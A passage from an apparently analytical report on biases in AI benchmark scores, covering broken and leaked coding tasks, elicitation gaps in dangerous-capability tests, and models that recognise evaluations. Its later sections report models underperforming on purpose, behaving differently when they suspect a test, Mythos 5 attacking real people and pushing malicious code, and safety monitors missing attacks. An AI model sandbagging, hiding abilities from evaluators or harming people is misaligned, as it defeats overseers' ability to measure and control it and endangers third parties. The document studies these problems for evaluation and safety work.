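3. Divide by the 531 sound tasks.
4. Let $m$ be the share of successes on sound tasks that depended on a remembered fix, and multiply by $1-m$.

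The result is

$$\theta = \frac{534 - 30 - 170g}{531} \times (1 - m).$$

If memory played no part in the sound tasks, so that $m$ is zero, the success rate depends almost entirely on $g$:

| Share of the other broken tasks passed ($g$) | With 200 broken tasks | With 249 broken tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 96% |
| 25% | 87% | 87% |
| 50% | 79% | 78% |
| 100% | 63% | 59% |

OpenAI's two groups of reviewers disagreed about whether 200 or 249 tasks are broken. The difference hardly matters except in the last row, so repeating the review to settle it would be a poor use of an engineer's time.

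Some evidence about $g$ comes from 27 tasks whose instructions Dan and colleagues repaired. Before the repair, every model configuration failed the same 18 tasks, and each of the other nine was passed by at least one configuration, so a typical configuration probably passed a third or fewer of the 27. These tasks may be unusually hard, since engineers repaired some of them because models kept failing them. A reasonable distribution for $g$ might run from 0 to 60%, with 25% most likely.

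The three models that Chen and colleagues tested on all of SWE-bench Verified lost between 8% and 24% of their successes when the projects were disguised. SWE-Bench Pro seems to have leaked less, so $m$ might range from 0 to 20%, with 5% most likely.

Triangular distributions, which rise steadily to the most likely value and then fall, give an average of about 79% and a 95% interval of roughly 67% to 89% once ordinary sampling error is included. The usual interval around the restricted score of 73.0% would be 70% to 76%. The wider interval better reflects the uncertainty, but its centre depends on the choice of $g$. An analyst who thought the model had passed about half of the 170 tasks would get an average of 72%.

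The unreviewed tasks add further uncertainty. If a tenth of the 445 are broken too, the average could be anywhere from 77%, if the model passed all the broken ones, to 86%, if it failed them all. Restricting internet access may also have stopped some legitimate work, although Cursor still let models download standard software packages.

With retrieval blocked, Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5 solved 638 of the 642 tasks (99.4%) in Scale AI's repaired benchmark. This suggests that many earlier failures were caused by problems with the tasks. It doesn't correct any earlier score, because Opus 5 is a different model and many of the instructions now contain details that the old ones lacked. Some of the 638 successes may also still depend on memory, because the fixes remain public and are older than the models.

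### Correcting FrontierMath

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a corrected version on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that the update addressed errors in 42% of problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338.

Scores rose after the correction and the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Epoch AI's announcement as copied in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. One would expect a rise if many of the errors were wrong reference answers. FrontierMath problems have exact answers that are hard to guess, so a model would rarely match a wrong one unless it made the same mistake as the problem's author. Models should then pass almost none of the faulty problems, and the true success rate should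 be near the top of the range. If all 147 faulty problems had been impossible to pass, a model that passed 140 of the original 350 would have had a raw score of 40% but a success rate of 69% on the 203 sound problems.

Epoch AI could rerun models on the corrected problems, so it did not have to rely on such reasoning. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes two faulty problems that it fixed in January 2026. In one, only the grading program was wrong, so Epoch AI regraded the saved answers without rerunning any models. In the other, the problem itself was wrong, so the saved answers were no use. Epoch AI reran every model that had scored above 10%, and two solved the corrected version.

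### What data would narrow the range

The most useful addition would be a list of the broken tasks with the model's result on each, which would replace the range from 73% to 100% with a single figure. If the model with 587 passes had passed 100 of the 200 broken tasks, its success rate on sound tasks would be 487/531, or 92%. A developer that has audited a benchmark and kept its own logs can calculate this figure without new runs.

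Engineers could check a random sample of the unreviewed tasks. If they reviewed 100 of the 445 and found five broken, the 95% interval for the share of broken tasks would be about 2% to 11%, or 10 to 50 more broken tasks. They should look at successful attempts as well as failures, because they can spot a weak test only when it accepts a bad fix. Scale AI's method of having a second engineer solve the task from the instructions alone would help separate hard tasks from impossible ones.

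Measuring the effect of retrieval requires a second run of the same model with lookups blocked and everything else unchanged. The effect of memory is harder to measure, because nobody can remove a fix from a trained model. Evaluators could write new tasks from bugs fixed after the model's training ended, using the same projects and rules. At a success rate near 80%, about 370 new tasks would be enough to estimate the gap between scores on the old and new tasks with a margin of 5 points. Some of that gap might arise because the new tasks are harder. Evaluators could check this with an older model whose training ended before either set of fixes became public, since memory could not explain any gap in its scores.

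## Whether a low score shows that a model lacks an ability

Leaked answers and weak tests inflate a coding model's score. In safety evaluations, a score that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high. A developer may report that its model cannot carry out a harmful task and release it on that basis, when the model could have done the task with better tools or more attempts.

### A score is a minimum

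If a model solves 30 of 100 tasks, and the solutions are its own work, it can solve at least those 30. The 70 failures show only that the model failed with the setup the tester chose. It might solve more with a better scaffold, a larger computing budget or extra training.

Let $s$ be the score and $u$ the share of failed tasks that the model would solve with the best elicitation. The best achievable score is

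$$\theta = s + u(1-s).$$

The difference between $\theta$ and $s$ is the elicitation gap, and $u$ is a bias parameter. With no assumption about $u$, the best achievable score could be anything from 30% to 100%. The 30% comes from the data, but any upper bound below 100% depends on an assumption about experiments nobody ran.

"Best elicitation" also needs a definition. A hobbyist with a chatbot subscription can get much less out of a model than a government that has stolen its weights and can train it further, so the size of the gap depends on who is using the model.

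Suppose the developer treats a model as dangerous if it can solve 50% of 100 tasks, and reports a score of 30%. The conclusion changes if better elicitation would solve 20 of the 70 failed tasks, so the tipping point for $u$ is 29%. Accounting for random error lowers the tipping point. The one-sided 95% upper limit for the score is 37.5%, and at that score a $u$ of 20% would reach the threshold.

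A regulator could also start from the largest gap it considers plausible and work out the highest score that would still support a claim of safety:

| Largest plausible share of failures that more effort would fix | Highest score that keeps the model below 50% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 20% | 37.5% |
| 40% | 17% |
| 50% or more | None |

### How large the gap might be

The clearest evidence comes from comparisons that keep the model the same. On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 77.2% to 82.0% by using parallel attempts, and in Epoch AI's tests, changing only the scaffold shifted Kimi K2 Thinking's score by up to 15 points.

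It is not obvious how to carry such a gap over to another test. Applied to a score of 30%, Anthropic's improvement could mean three different things:

| What stays the same between the tests | Score after more effort |
|---|---|
| The gain of 4.8 points | 35% |
| The ratio by which the odds of success rose (1.35) | 37% |
| The share of failures fixed (21%) | 45% |

None of these reaches 50%. A 15-point gain from a better scaffold would not be enough either, but the two gains together might come very close. Both gains were measured on a popular coding test for which developers have spent years improving their tools. The gap could be larger on an unfamiliar test of a dangerous skill. Neither comparison included extra training.

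Giving a model more attempts can also raise its score a lot, depending on how its failures are distributed across tasks. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, it would solve about 97% of them given ten attempts at each. If it always solves the same 30 tasks and never the other 70, it would still solve only those 30 after ten attempts. The average score per attempt is 30% in both cases, so readers can't tell them apart unless the tester publishes results for each task.

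Even those results leave room for doubt. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task has a 53% chance of failing six times in a row, but an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. This is a serious problem if the user can recognise a success and discard the failures.

### Tuning before the test

METR separates tuning from measurement in its time-horizon tests. Its staff first try a new model on a small development set of tasks, where they choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger, separate test set. Afterwards they check for cheating and whether the model had enough tokens, the units of text it reads and writes. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

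Tuning the scaffold on the scored tasks would probably make the score too high, for the same reason that the best of several versions scores too high. The separate development set prevents this. The budget check detects one cause of scores that are too low. But neither step shows what the model could do with a scaffold that METR did not try.

Testers often have less time before a release. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and ran a few evaluations. It relied mainly on earlier trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks.

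Sometimes the tasks are too easy to establish a ceiling on a model's ability. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and reported that it could not use them to put an upper bound on the model's capabilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said that a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information. According to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic has the same difficulty because its best task-based tests of automated research have saturated. More elicitation cannot fix this, because once a model solves nearly every task, those tasks cannot reveal what else it can do.

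Other kinds of evidence can help fill the gap. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR based its agreement instead on its own tests and on the lack of public reports, after Claude Opus 4.6 was released, that the model had automated research in any key field. Thousands of users trying a model provide a great deal of elicitation, but this evidence comes only after release, which is too late for a very dangerous ability.

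### Outdated models in academic papers

Academic papers can mislead readers in the same way if they test an old model with little effort and conclude that "AI" cannot do something. In *Frontier Lag*, released in May and later revised, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how common this is. They searched a database for papers on language models from January 2022 to April 2026. Of 112,303 candidates, they kept 18,574 that tested a named model in an applied field such as medicine, law or coding. A language model extracted details from the titles and abstracts, and from the full text of 4,766 papers.

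They counted a paper as a compound failure if it met all three of these conditions:

1. Its main model was at least 12 points behind the best one available on Epoch AI's capability index, or roughly one generation.
2. It used a bare prompt or default effort although a scaffolded setup existed for that family of models, or it did not say whether available reasoning or tools were switched on.
3. It drew a conclusion about AI in general and had no human or professional comparison.

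Among the 8,921 papers in fields where they expected a human comparison, 8.9% met all three conditions. The rate rises to 36.8% if meeting either half of the third condition is enough.

The second condition partly depends on reporting, because a paper fails it if the researchers switched reasoning on but did not say so. Only 21.2% of the full texts on models with a reasoning mode stated the setting. A high failure rate therefore shows that readers often cannot tell how hard the researchers tried, which is itself a problem, but not that most researchers tried too little.

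The size of the lag also depends on when the models are assumed to have been tested. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind the best one, but only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of the test. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. The median lag is 14.84 points if they assume no delay and 3.83 if they assume a year. In 746 papers with a stated date and a usable capability score, the median lag was 3.52 points. Papers that give a date may be more careful than others, so the true figure could be higher than 3.52, but 10.45 is probably too large.

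Gringras and Salahshoor found no sign that papers with negative results had tested weaker models than papers with positive results. The difference was −0.29 points, with a 95% interval from −0.79 to +0.20. They did not repeat any of the tests with newer models, so nobody knows how many of the negative conclusions would change.

They also illustrate how small losses compound. Nine steps that each keep 90% of a model's performance leave 39% of it. In their example, nine downgrades take a score on SWE-bench Verified from 80.8% to 9.9%. That drop is not an estimate of one model's elicitation gap, because several steps also switch to a weaker model and six of the nine are interpolated from other comparisons.

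### Models that suspect a test

A model may also score low because it recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2025 that models can sometimes deliberately underperform when told to, but it had no evidence that they did so spontaneously. Behavioural tests have a similar weakness, since a model may behave better when it suspects a test.

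This problem seems to be growing. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some properties are weakening faster than they expected.

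Suspecting a test does not necessarily change what a model does. Anthropic tried to measure whether it did for Mythos 5.2 by examining the model's internal activity during behavioural audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) recounts that a judge model linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. Cheema complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

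We cannot answer that question from the 43% alone. Suppose the model misbehaved in 1% of all transcripts, all of them among the 57% that awareness did not affect. If, without that awareness, it would have misbehaved at the same rate in the other 43%, the true rate is 1/0.57, or about 1.8%. But a model might be most suspicious in the scenarios where it would otherwise misbehave. With no assumption about the affected transcripts, the true rate could be anything from 1% to 44%.

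The error can also go the other way. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied a security incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in an AISI test. In replications, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. A model may therefore behave worse when it believes that nothing is real. But the researchers warn against dismissing such cases as artefacts of testing, because the model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people.

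XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better. Better training and greater awareness of being tested would both reduce bad results, so the results alone cannot settle the disagreement.

### Why fixed error rates fail

The Rogan-Gladen correction works if the true-positive rate is unrelated to how able the model is. But a more able model is probably better at recognising a test, so the error may depend on the very ability that the test is supposed to measure. Consider two hypothetical models, one of which hides much of what it can do:

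| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks it can solve | 40% | 80% |
| Share of those that it solves in the test | 90% | 45% |
| Score | 36% | 36% |
| Score corrected with the weaker model's rate | 40% | 40% |

The correction is right for the weaker model but misses half of the stronger model's ability. Regrading can reveal a judge's mistakes, but it doesn't help here because the stronger model's recorded answers are wrong. The evaluator needs to know how the model would have answered if it had not suspected a test, and finding out requires another test, which the model may also suspect.

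Evaluators can partly correct for a model's awareness of being tested by looking only at runs in which it does not mention being tested. Anthropic's alignment researchers chose their main case studies this way in one audit, but cautioned that this was far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness.

METR (2026) raised the same concern about an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed mainly about the "sensitivity" of the alignment assessment, a term epidemiologists use for the true-positive rate. It thought that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results, and it pointed to some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. We cannot tell from those cases how much the assessment misses overall.

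### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities that would help a model act against its developer unnoticed. The report lists as a limitation that these capabilities may be stronger, and awareness of testing more common, than Anthropic believes.

In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was indeed low. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected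 a higher risk.

The reviewers agreed with Anthropic mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. Their conclusion is only as strong as the evidence for those limits, so the elicitation gap matters even to an argument about how models behave. A second review, two weeks later, shows how uncertain such limits can be. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

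### A useful minimum or false comfort

Some evaluators respond by claiming only a minimum. AISI built a monitor to detect models that cheat on tests, checked it against cheating that people had identified by hand, and told readers to treat its counts as lower bounds. A lower bound can justify action without any assumption about the gap between a model's score and its ability. If a model's confirmed successes put it above a danger threshold, more elicitation could only strengthen the case. If the score is below the threshold, a regulator can at least use the tipping point to see how much undiscovered ability the model could have before the safety claim fails.

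The opposing view is that readers will treat the adjusted figure as a ceiling. If an analyst adds ten points to a score "for elicitation", the problem seems to have been dealt with, when the ten points may be a guess. Measured performance can change by far more than any ordinary safety margin. Faisal (2026), in *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks*, reports an AISI study in which one safety monitor's measured miss rate rose from 0.2% to 23% when researchers put more effort into the test.

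A lower bound on a model's ability is a good reason to add precautions but a poor reason to remove them, so the critics are right about claims of safety and the defenders are right about claims of danger. A developer that wants a low score on a dangerous skill can get one by putting less effort into elicitation. Publishing a tipping point without describing the elicitation would reward that developer.

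### Measuring the missing effort

The most direct evidence would come from testing one model on the same tasks with increasing effort, through larger budgets, better scaffolds, and finally extra training on similar tasks. Several independent teams should try this, because one team's scores may stop rising only because that team has run out of ideas.

Each time someone invents a better scaffold, evaluators could also use it to retest older models that developers had declared safe, and record what share of the tasks each model originally failed it can now solve. After 19 such models, the chance that the next one has a larger share than any of them would be 1 in 20, if it is no different in kind from the others. That condition is doubtful if newer models recognise more often that they are being tested.

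To test methods of detecting deliberate underperformance, researchers need cases where they know whether a model is hiding an ability. AISI published an auditing game in December 2025 that evaluated ten such methods. In a game like this, one team prepares models that hide an ability and another team tries to identify them, so researchers can measure each method's true-positive rate. That rate may not apply to a model that learned to hide an ability without anyone training it to.

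Researchers can partly measure how a model is affected by suspecting that it is being tested. They could give it two versions of the same scenarios, one with more signs of being a test, and compare its behaviour. If the model misbehaves in 1% of runs of one version and 2% of the other, they would need about 2,300 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Finding no difference would show only that those particular signs did not matter, since the model might have recognised both versions as tests. To check for that, they would have to compare the results with records of the same model doing similar work for real users.
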